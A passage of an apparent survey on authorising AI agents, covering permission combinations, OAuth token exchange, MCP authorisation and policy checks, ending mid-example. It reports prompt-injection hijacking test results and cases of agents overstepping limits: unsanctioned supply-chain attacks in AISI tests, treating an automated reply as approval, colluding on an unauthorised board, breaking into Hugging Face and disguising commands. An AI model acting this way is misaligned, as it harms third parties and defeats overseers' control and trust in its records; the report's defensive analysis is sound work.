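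### Combinations of permitted actions

An agent may need to read a company's ledger and email a supplier. If it reads the ledger first, the email could disclose the company's accounts to the supplier. An authorisation check that considers each call separately would permit both.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions. Five permissions can form 20 ordered pairs, while twenty can form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered sequences of three, which is too many to review by hand.

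Permissions can also add up to more than anyone intended. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorised to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two other agents, allowing each to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the company ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to record a shared limit and let an agent check and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item.

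The risk that separately permitted actions will cause harm in combination is older than AI. Accountants have long had one employee add a supplier to the books and another approve payments to it, because someone who could do both could pay a company that doesn't exist. Agents increase the risk because they can find a combination that nobody thought of and carry it out within seconds. But the problem applies only to checks that keep no record of earlier requests. Software that keeps a record can refuse the second action in a forbidden pair, and some systems that check each call do this.

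### Decisions that go out of date

Suppose the manager approves three payments at nine o'clock. The company disputes one of the invoices at ten, and the agent pays it at eleven using a token that is still valid. The six agencies warned about this kind of static check. Making a new authorisation decision for each request would prevent the payment, provided someone has updated the decision point to reflect the dispute.

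Withdrawing an agent's permission can't undo everything the agent has already started. It blocks future reads of a database, but the agent can still use information it has already copied. It also doesn't cancel a payment request that has reached the bank. A fresh check therefore has to cover pending requests as well as current permissions.

When a payment request times out, ordinary software can send it again with the same identifier, and the bank recognises the repeat and doesn't pay twice. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent can unintentionally bypass this safeguard. If a request to pay 1,400 dollars times out, the agent may make a new plan and split the amount into two payments of 700 dollars or switch to another payment tool. The new requests have new identifiers, so if the original payment did go through, the bank can't recognise the duplicate. This is the survey's clearest example of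 an older safeguard that relies on predictable software. The remedy is to hold back the 1,400 dollars from the agent's allowance until the bank confirms what happened to the original request, which may delay legitimate payments.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls in the course of a task, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being permitted but unintended. The 0.1 percent is an illustration, not a measurement. The chance that any one call is as intended is 0.999, and the chance that all 50 are is 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.951. The chance of at least one unintended action is therefore

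1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percent. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks should expect about 490 with at least one unintended action, none of which the access check will stop.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the calls are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. This is probably false, because an agent that misunderstands "overdue" at the start may apply the same mistake to every invoice. At 0.1 percent per call, the 10,000 tasks contain about 500 unintended calls on average whether or not the errors are independent. If the errors always came in groups of five within a task, they would affect only about 100 tasks. Clustering therefore reduces the number of affected tasks but increases the number of errors in each. The share of affected tasks can't exceed 5 percent as long as the average rate per call stays the same.

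The average may change, though. A forged email in a shared mailbox can raise the error rate for every task that reads the mailbox, and the attacker can keep rewriting the email. The 4.9 percent figure does not account for such attacks.

A narrower grant reduces the share of tasks that contain an unintended action because it forbids some of the unintended calls. If better limits on payees and amounts caused the check to refuse nine in ten of these calls, the rate of unintended calls that still got through would be 0.01 percent per call. About 0.5 percent of tasks would then contain an unintended action.

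### The case for the existing models

Access control has never required its subjects to be predictable. An airline limits what a boarding agent can do on its computer because he might do things outside his job. Companies have used roles to control clerks' access for decades, even though employees misread instructions, get tired and occasionally steal, and no employer can list beforehand everything a clerk will do with a mailbox.

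The check also remains deterministic, however erratic the agent is. Let *r* be the probability that the agent proposes a forbidden payment, and *e* the probability that the payment gets past enforcement once proposed. The probability that the money moves is *r* × *e*. If every request goes through a check that works, *e* is zero, so the payment is blocked whether *r* is one in a thousand or nine in ten. Training and prompting cannot provide this guarantee, which holds at any temperature setting and even for a hijacked model.

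On this view, many agents are unsafe because they lack a real authorisation step, not because the older authorisation models are flawed. *AgentCap* (2026) argues that agents with tools often propose and authorise an action in a single step, so a prompt injection faces no authorisation check. *Before the Tool Call* calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem", where alignment means getting a model to pursue what people want. It compares today's agents to early shared computers that lacked role-based access control.

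The guarantee requires a deterministic decision point, which some agent designs lack. *MetaPermit* (2026) divides earlier systems into two families. Systems with fixed policies always give the same verdict for the same input, but handle open-ended requests poorly. Systems that use a language model to work out the permissions can handle new requests, but may produce different policies for similar tasks. If the company asked a model to turn "pay whatever we owe" into a rule, the check itself would become uncertain.

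The comparison with employees is also imperfect. NIST points out that agents can act far faster and at far greater scale than people. A clerk who misreads an instruction might pay a few wrong invoices before a colleague notices, while an agent could pay hundreds. A clerk also risks dismissal or prosecution, and will usually ask someone if a request looks odd. Employers rely on both when they give clerks wide permissions. A role that is safe for a clerk may therefore be too broad for an agent, which is a reason to narrow the role rather than abandon roles altogether.

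Finally, *e* is zero only if the agent can't break or avoid the check. NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may gain more by exploiting vulnerabilities or finding abandoned credentials. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a simulated, hardened company network in every completed run of a British government test.

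The reply defeats the general argument that access control is useless for an unpredictable agent. It doesn't resolve the objection about actions within the agent's permissions, because the check correctly permits them. The claim about plans still holds in that grants are hard to write, and the claim about purposes still holds wherever the purpose depends on facts that the decision point doesn't have. Combinations and stale decisions are mostly problems for checks that keep no history or happen only once. An organisation can replace those checks and keep its roles and attributes, although a payment that an agent reworks after a timeout remains hard to catch. *AC4A* similarly argues that access control can't directly prevent attacks such as phishing in traditional systems, but that no system is secure without it.

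### A new class of actor or an extension of old standards

AEGIS (2026), a project that writes specifications for governing AI agents, argues that agents need a category of their own. It submitted this argument in March 2026 to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which was collecting comments on agent identity. Existing identity systems recognise people and service accounts, which ordinary programs use. AEGIS says an agent differs from both because its identity lasts but its intentions change from task to task, and because the party that delegated the work remains accountable for it.

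AEGIS maintains that roles and attributes, as organisations currently use them, leave a choice between permissions broad enough to be dangerous and permissions too narrow to be useful. Its alternative, Intent-Bound Access Control, adds the purpose of the action to the decision:

*f*(identity, action, intent context)

In a NIST blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo start from the opposite position. Drawing on public comments about the NCCoE concept paper and discussions with companies, they see many of the problems as old mistakes that organisations are repeating, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and access that is far too broad. They expect established identity standards to provide the foundation for agents, but acknowledge that the standards will have to evolve. They also accept that agents pose new difficulties, since an agent with broad instructions may try several unexpected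 routes to its goal.

Fisher and Galluzzo also want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The remaining disagreement is mainly about intent. The formula from AEGIS adds less here than its name suggests, because a company could already send the agent's purpose as an extra property of the request and have an attribute-based rule test it.

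Finding someone to vouch for that purpose is harder. A hijacked agent can supply a convincing false statement of its intent, and a statement from the manager may be as vague as her original instruction. AEGIS has identified a fact that many access decisions need, but NIST argues more convincingly that organisations can convey it through existing mechanisms. AEGIS also promotes its own specifications as the reference for the new category, so it has an interest in showing that the old categories are inadequate.

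Another reader who commented on NIST's post described what could still go wrong under either approach. Everyone may know each agent's identity, and each authorisation may be valid, yet the organisation may lose track of whether the agent is still working within the authority it first received. The reader added that asking a person at every change of direction wouldn't solve this. Fisher and Galluzzo explain why in the post, warning that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

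### What the hijacking tests measured

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested how easily attackers can redirect an agent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the centre's newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The results are out of date as a measure of what models can resist, but the test design is still instructive.

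CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments. In each test, the agent received a legitimate task and encountered material containing an attacker's instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. The strongest known attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

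In another experiment, CAISI repeated attacks involving five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 percent for a single attempt to 80 percent over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the rate over 25 attempts would have been close to 100 percent. Attacks must therefore have failed much more consistently in some cases than in others, so a single average is a poor guide to any one agent. The five tasks also differed widely in potential harm, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files.

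Later results come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the 464 participants made 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3 percent). The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI found that more capable models weren't uniformly safer, and that attacks that worked on more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too.

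Even a 0.5 percent attack success rate gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 200 would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The competition's percentages reflect how skilled and persistent the participants were, so they aren't the probability that an ordinary email will hijack an agent. Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. The models in the published results are no longer the newest.

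CAISI has also tested a commercial product, ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the agent and combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. The potential harm was so broad because the agent had the user's own access.

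These tests are good evidence that a model can't be relied on to enforce its own permissions, but they show much less about whether authorisation works. In AgentDojo, a hijacking succeeds when the agent completes the attacker's task with the tools it has. The published rates don't show how many of those actions a narrower grant or a separate decision point would have blocked.

### Agents that left their authorised scope

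An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. AISI, a British government body, encountered this while testing the hacking skills of seven models in 122 runs against simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI, the agents had authority to attack only those networks, but AISI had also given them live internet access to download tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI thinks the lack of explicit instructions on how the agents could use the internet may have contributed. In terms of the earlier sets, the agents' access was wider than the authority AISI meant to give them.

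AISI then built a simulation to study this behaviour safely, and published the results on 28 September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent faced a difficult security exercise. The instructions named the systems it could attack, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses of every tool and outside system, so the agent couldn't harm anything real. The researchers ran each scenario five times and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such activity.

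Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people depend on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The model was about to become OpenAI's flagship when AISI tested it. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which Souly and colleagues tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent could get any further, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

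Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on outside targets. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most violations in early testing, Astra attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. But that sentence was only part of the prompt. The internet appeared to be open in the simulation, so no access check refused the agent when it went beyond its principal's wishes. A real network rule that blocked outside connections would have stopped them whatever the agent decided, as long as the rule held.

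Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of the runs in those ten scenarios. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44 percent of runs. In some cases its written reasoning had already identified the message as automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. This illustrates the difference Zhou and Zhang draw between information and authority. The automated reply had no authority to extend the scope, but the agent alone decided what the reply meant. An approval has to come from an identifiable person with the right to give it, and something other than the agent has to check that it does.

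Souly and colleagues regard simulation awareness as the main limitation. The model may behave differently when it detects that its surroundings aren't real, and they think this may account for some of the violations. The scenarios were also designed to tempt an agent, and the usual safeguards were off. So 29.2 percent isn't an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. The test also didn't compare different access controls.

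OpenAI's safety documentation, by contrast, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. The flagged behaviour included using a service's credential to read private messages and bypassing an application's access controls to create user accounts.

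Those rates are far below the 490 per 10,000 in the worked example, but they count only serious misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged, and a duplicate payment might not qualify. They also don't contradict AISI's findings, because Astra may behave better than Sol in routine coding and worse in a hard security exercise where every permitted approach has failed. An organisation deciding how much authority to give an agent needs results for its own kind of work, including tasks that can't be done as asked.

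### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

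OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

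The message board supports the claim that a permission doesn't limit the purpose of its use. The agents had permission to install software packages from a shared store, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and they used that permission to communicate. Checking only whether an agent was allowed to install packages would not have stopped them, because they were allowed to.

The incident also supports the claim about combinations, on a larger scale than the example of the agent with two purchasing assistants. Some agents took on risky experiments to benefit the others, and the group reached goals that no agent could have reached alone. Limiting each agent's permissions would not by itself have limited what the group could do.

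The break-in was a different kind of failure. The agents had no authority to enter Hugging Face's systems. METR quotes reasoning in which they acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they carried it out anyway. Hugging Face's defences failed to stop them, so the assumption that enforcement always holds was wrong in this case.

METR's figures are not a measure of how often agents in general behave like this. The 1,200 were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI started, many had impossible tasks, and some ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. An accounting agent with a solvable task is in a very different situation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The records were also incomplete, and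 some were false. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one of its commands as a different one.

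## Identifying an agent and passing it authority

Each time the invoice agent calls the payment service, the service has to identify the calling program and check who gave it authority to pay. Engineers have standards for both tasks, most of them older than language-model agents. These standards work well when one agent acts for one person, but much less well when that agent passes work to another agent.

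### The shortcuts NIST warns against

Giving the invoice agent the finance manager's password is the quickest way to get it running, but the payment service then can't distinguish her payments from the agent's. Fisher and Galluzzo, in their blog post for NIST, object mainly that this destroys accountability. Financial and health services in particular need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that people can't later deny their own transactions. If the agent pays an invoice twice under the manager's name, she can deny doing it, and the company can't show whether she is right.

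A developer might instead give the agent an API key, a fixed string that grants access to a service. The key doesn't prove who is presenting it, so anyone who copies it can use it, often for everything the service offers. A long-lived access token may at least carry a scope, but it also works for whoever holds it, which is why engineers call it a bearer token. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. These credentials can also far outlast the work, as when an agent that runs for ten minutes uses a key valid for a year.

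Running the agent on the manager's own computer, under her login, combines these problems. The agent can do whatever her account can do, every command it runs is attributed to her, and its keys tend to end up in local files. The company also struggles to keep a central register of such agents. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally and advises them to use a sandbox or similarly hardened environment.

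The post offers no measurements of agents, but none seem necessary, because a thief can use a copied key whether a person or an agent left it exposed. The problem is harder to fix in consumer services, because a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. NIST says efforts to give agents credentials tied to their users are still at an early stage.

### A name for the program

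The invoice agent starts up on a company server without a credential. Storing a password in its files would recreate the problem, so something else has to confirm its identity. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming running programs, or workloads. SPIRE, the software that most directly implements it, works in four steps.

1. SPIRE verifies the machine, for instance with evidence from the cloud provider that runs it.
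2. A SPIRE process on the machine examines the new program, checking details such as which account runs it and which software image it came from.
3. If the details match an entry that an administrator has registered, SPIRE issues an identity document. This is a certificate or a signed token with a name in it, such as company.example/accounts-agent.
4. SPIRE replaces the document and its keys automatically before they expire.

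The agent can now prove its name to other services without anyone giving it a secret in advance. The name identifies the program, but not the task or the person it is working for. Two copies of the accounts agent, one serving the finance manager and the other a colleague, will have the same name unless the administrator registers them separately.

### The manager's grant

Two further standards involve the manager. One of them, OpenID Connect, handles her login. She signs in with the company's identity provider, and the agent's application receives a signed statement of who she is. That statement proves that she logged in but doesn't give anyone permission to pay.

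OAuth supplies the permission. Its latest version, OAuth 2.1, was still a draft when Dantuluri and Sundi cited it in August 2026. In its main flow, the application sends the manager's browser to an authorisation server, where she signs in and approves a scope such as "make payments". The server sends back a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token.

An extra step called PKCE protects the code on its way back to the application. The application generates a random secret and sends only a hash of it (a value from which the secret can't be recovered) with the first request. It reveals the secret when it redeems the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret.

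### A token that names both

The agent now has its own identity document and a token that stands for the manager's consent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, define how to combine the two. The agent sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the manager, and an actor token, which represents itself. It can also name the service it wants to call. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new one. For the first invoice, the contents might look like this:

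```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The expiry (`exp`) is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 09:05 UTC on 7 October 2026, so the token would last five minutes if it were issued at 09:00. The scope allows payments without specifying an amount or payee, though finer-grained requests can add those.

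Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity and everyone can see that it represents the manager. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the manager, as it would if the `act` line were removed from the example. The server can still restrict an impersonation token to one scope, a few minutes or a single use. But the payment service couldn't apply a rule such as "agents may pay only accounts on file", because the token wouldn't show that an agent was calling. The service's log would record a payment by the manager, as if she had shared her password.

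The standard supports both, and whoever runs the authorisation server chooses between them. The actor token is optional, and the server may omit the agent's name from the result even when the agent supplies one. A company that wants to tell its agents from its staff therefore has to configure the server to name the agent.

### When the agent hands work on

Suppose the accounts agent reads the invoices itself but hands the payments to a second agent. If it simply passes on its token, the payment agent acquires all the same authority and the log still names the accounts agent. The better course is another exchange, which puts the new actor in front and nests the earlier one inside it:

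`"act": { "sub": "payment-agent", "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" } }`

Under RFC 8693, the payment service may consider only the token's top-level contents and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors in the chain "remain informational only" (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). The payment service can log the accounts agent's involvement, but it shouldn't refuse the payment on the grounds that the accounts agent should not have passed it on. The authorisation server has to check for that during the token exchange. The standard also doesn't define how to preserve and validate the chain over several exchanges, so a service can't assume that the chain is complete.

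The scope also doesn't have to shrink at each step. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token might have a narrower scope than the old one, but they don't require it. The request can omit the scope, and the server's policy determines what the server returns. If *S*<sub>1</sub> is the accounts agent's scope and *S*<sub>2</sub> the payment agent's, a careful company wants *S*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>1</sub> and has to write that rule itself.

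An agent can also request more access than it needs, because a single request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service. If an agent that has to read the ledger and change the supplier records requests "read" and "write" at both, it gets four rights, including the right to change the ledger. Using a separate token for each service would avoid this.

The exchange also leaves the old token as valid as before. Jones and colleagues describe it as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the tokens, so cancelling the manager's token won't necessarily cancel the payment agent's. They also warn that if a server lets unidentified programs exchange tokens, a thief with one stolen token could turn it into others.

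Two proposals from 2026 are meant to repair the chain. In the June version of their draft, Prasad and colleagues define six ways of recording it, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose, since a company may not want an outside supplier to learn the names of all its internal agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an actor or classify its type. Both documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which have no authority as standards. They expire on 17 December and 1 November 2026 respectively unless renewed.

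### What the newer specifications add

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), published as a standard in 2023 as RFC 9449, helps prevent the use of stolen tokens. The agent creates a cryptographic key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each call, the agent uses the private key to sign a short message stating the type of request, its address and the time. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce that signature. Like other identity checks, DPoP doesn't stop a hijacked agent.

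Transaction Tokens apply after a request enters a company's systems. A service at the boundary issues a short-lived signed token that records whose request it is and some of its details. The internal services pass this token along, and none of them can alter it unnoticed. If the token recorded the payee, for example, a later agent couldn't substitute another one without being detected. According to NIST, the specification is still in progress and is meant to carry the context of an authorisation through chains of people and agents, and to help ensure that authority narrows along the way.

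The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets a company's identity provider vouch for an employee to another application's authorisation server. A JWT is a signed token in a common web format, like the payment token above. The agent's application gets the assertion from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token, so the employee doesn't have to approve each connection in a browser. Whoever sets the company's policy now makes the decision instead of the finance manager. She has fewer requests to approve without reading, but she can no longer refuse one. NIST calls the grant an emerging standard, though products already use it. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) reports that it underlies an enterprise extension to the Model Context Protocol released on 18 June.

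WIMSE, which NIST also lists as emerging, builds on SPIFFE and OAuth. It is meant to let programs prove their identity to one another when a request crosses platforms that name workloads differently. That would help if the accounts agent ran with one cloud provider and the payment agent with another.

### The Model Context Protocol, step by step

Most agents reach their tools through a common interface, and the most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP development kits a month. The 28 July 2026 version tightened the rules on authorisation, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out. In MCP's terms, the agent's application is the client and the tool is the server. If the payment service runs an MCP server, the agent's first call goes as follows.

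1. The client calls the payment server without a token. The server refuses, tells the client where to find a description of itself, and should name the scope that the call needs.
2. The client fetches the description, which lists the authorisation servers that the payment server trusts. It doesn't have to guess, or rely on an address from an email.
3. The client reads the authorisation server's own description. If this doesn't confirm support for PKCE, the client must stop.
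4. The client identifies itself. It may have an identifier from an earlier arrangement. Otherwise it can use a web address as its identifier, and the authorisation server reads a description of the client there.
5. The client notes which authorisation server it expects to hear from and opens the manager's browser. The request includes the PKCE hash, the scopes and the name of the payment server. The manager signs in and approves.
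6. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, usually with its own identifier. The client compares this with its note and rejects the response if they differ.
7. The client trades the code and the PKCE secret for an access token, naming the payment server again.
8. The client sends the token with every request. The payment server must check that the token is valid and meant for it.
9. If the agent attempts something that the token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then go back to the authorisation server for a broader token and retry.

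The comparison in step 6 guards against an attacker who runs one authorisation server and tries to collect codes that belong to another. The previous version only encouraged this comparison (Dissanayaka, 2026, *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*). A related rule forbids a client to reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes).

The check in step 8 matters because many servers may trust the same identity provider. Without the check, a malicious tool that received the agent's token could present it to the payment server. For the same reason, a payment server that needs to call a bank must get a separate token and may not forward the agent's. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can create a confused deputy.

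### What the protocol leaves to the implementer

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that communicate directly with the client on the same computer take credentials from their environment instead of following this flow, and NIST's concerns about local agents start with this practice. The specification leaves the design of the authorisation server open, including its policy for granting scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) only recommends short-lived tokens, and the core protocol uses bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it at the server it was meant for.

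Whoever runs the tool also decides how much a scope covers. If the payment server doesn't name a scope in step 1, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to be a minimum, but an operator can put anything on it. When the client returns for a broader token in step 9, it requests its earlier scopes along with the missing one, to avoid losing permissions it still needs. The flow has no step for giving a scope back, so an agent that needed write access once, early in a long task, may well still have it at the end.

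The implementer also has to handle the manager's consent. OAuth records it once, when she approves the grant. As Dissanayaka observes, the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways she never imagined, and software outside the protocol has to determine whether she would still agree. MCP also lets a tool request more information from her during a task. NIST warns that this feature could be used to obtain her password, which would bring back the shared credential, and notes that MCP's guidance advises against using it for sensitive information.

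SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST from a company that builds digital credentials, argues that MCP permissions are often under-specified and that requiring a person to approve each new connection causes too much friction. It proposes a lasting identity for each agent, with narrow permissions that software grants for one task or session. The enterprise extension reduces the number of approvals but doesn't by itself narrow the permissions.

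Many operators haven't adopted even the existing rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40 percent of which exposed tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one authentication flaw. These results predate the stricter July version of the specification, but that version can't protect a server whose operator leaves out authorisation.

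### An authorisation broker tested against a hijacked agent

In *Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi ask what would happen if an attacker controlled everything an agent's model wrote. They consider four threats: confused deputies, stolen tokens, agents that gain permissions beyond their task, and compromised sub-agents. From these they derive eight requirements. Authority should trace back to a person, narrow at each step, stay bound to one program, expire quickly and be easy to withdraw. Keys should change regularly, logs should reveal tampering, and authorisation decisions should be made outside the model.

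They then examined four common ways of building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The first three met none of the requirements by default, though none is presented as an authorisation system. MCP met some requirements, most of them only partly, but doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. These judgements depend on how one reads a specification. The paper's two tables differ on whether MCP partly covers key changes, withdrawal and logging, and both give it full credit for short-lived tokens, though the specification only recommends them.

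None of the nine standards reviewed in the paper, from OpenID Connect to DPoP, covered the whole list, so the paper introduces a broker of about 160 lines that combines several of the ideas. Each time an agent delegates, the broker issues a new token that is narrower than the previous one, expires quickly and works only for the receiving program. It also checks every tool call. In tests, the broker blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed around one broad token.

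Some of these numbers are less impressive than they look. Random forgeries should fail against any sound signature scheme. The 1.5 actions only reflect the size of the tasks that the researchers chose to delegate, and somebody has to define such a task before the broker can enforce it. A token for "payments up to 10,000 dollars" would still let the forged email divert a payment. As the researchers expected, an attacker who could pass as the victim's program could also use its stolen token, so the scheme is only as secure as the identity checks it relies on. The tests didn't use a language model, and the code isn't public.

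The result that holds up best is that each tool a company adds is another one a hijacked agent can misuse if the agent has a broad token, but not if its token covers only one task.

### Delegation as a live record

In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) doubt that tokens are the right place to record delegation. A token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, while the agent's circumstances change and the chain of agents grows. They instead keep delegations in a central database, which the system consults each time it checks access. They build on relationship-based access control, in which a person's links to a resource determine her access. For example, she can open a document because she belongs to the group that owns its folder.

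Their overlay adds agents to a company's existing rules without changing what people may do:

*who may view* = *people who already could* ∪ (*agents active in the right scope* ∩ *agents to whom those people delegated*)

A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time, a location or a limit on how many times agents may pass it on. If the manager's delegation expires at ten o'clock, the next check after ten fails, even if the agents still hold tokens.

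Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay leaves people's own access unchanged. They also prove that its check admits an agent only if the agent has an active session in a suitable scope and an unbroken chain of valid delegations from a person who may access the resource herself. The proofs assume that the company has set up its rules correctly, and the overlay protects a resource only if every request goes through the check.

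They also timed the checks, using OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation engine, and artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, half of the checks took less than 7 milliseconds. Across the tests, the overlay raised the median time by at most 32 percent, but the average more than doubled in the largest cases because a minority of checks were much slower. The comparison is slightly unfair to the overlay, which had to handle updates as well as checks. Even so, a few milliseconds is a more realistic figure than the 2.6 microseconds that Dantuluri and Sundi report for their broker, which didn't have to search a large database of relationships.

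The proofs leave two gaps that matter for the invoice agent. First, they don't establish that authority narrows at each step. Ibrahim and Li say that deciding which of two scopes is narrower depends on the field of work, and leave it to whoever designs the policy. Second, the theorem requires that some authorised person delegated to the agent, but not that the agent is working for that person at the time. Suppose the accounts agent serves both the finance manager and the head of payroll, and has a session that covers the payroll folder. Under the current rule, it could open that folder while carrying out the finance manager's task, which would make it a confused deputy with a valid chain of delegation. Registering a separate agent for each person would prevent this, but would create many more identities to manage.

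## Deciding whether each action is allowed

A valid token lets the accounts agent use the payment service, but each call still needs a check on whether the agent may make that particular payment. Developers usually have to add that check themselves, because the agent frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited don't authorise individual calls by default.

### One payment through the check

Suppose the finance manager names the three overdue invoices, numbered 2041, 2042 and 2043. The company turns her instruction into a rule that permits a payment only if all of these conditions hold:

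- The payee is the supplier's account in the company's records.
- The amount is 1,400 dollars.
- The invoice number is on her list, and the ledger shows the invoice as unpaid.
- The time is before 12:00 UTC on 7 October 2026.

At 09:02 the model proposes to pay invoice 2041. The enforcement point intercepts this tool call, which consists of a tool's name and typed arguments such as an amount. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls because an agent affects the outside world only through them. A program can also test a typed amount far more reliably than it can interpret the model's reasoning.

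The enforcement point then describes the request to the decision point. In the format of the Authorization API, which comes from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, the message could look like this:

```
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-agent" },
  "action": {
    "name": "pay",
    "properties": { "amount": 1400, "payee": "account-ending-7731" }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "bank-account", "id": "company-main" },
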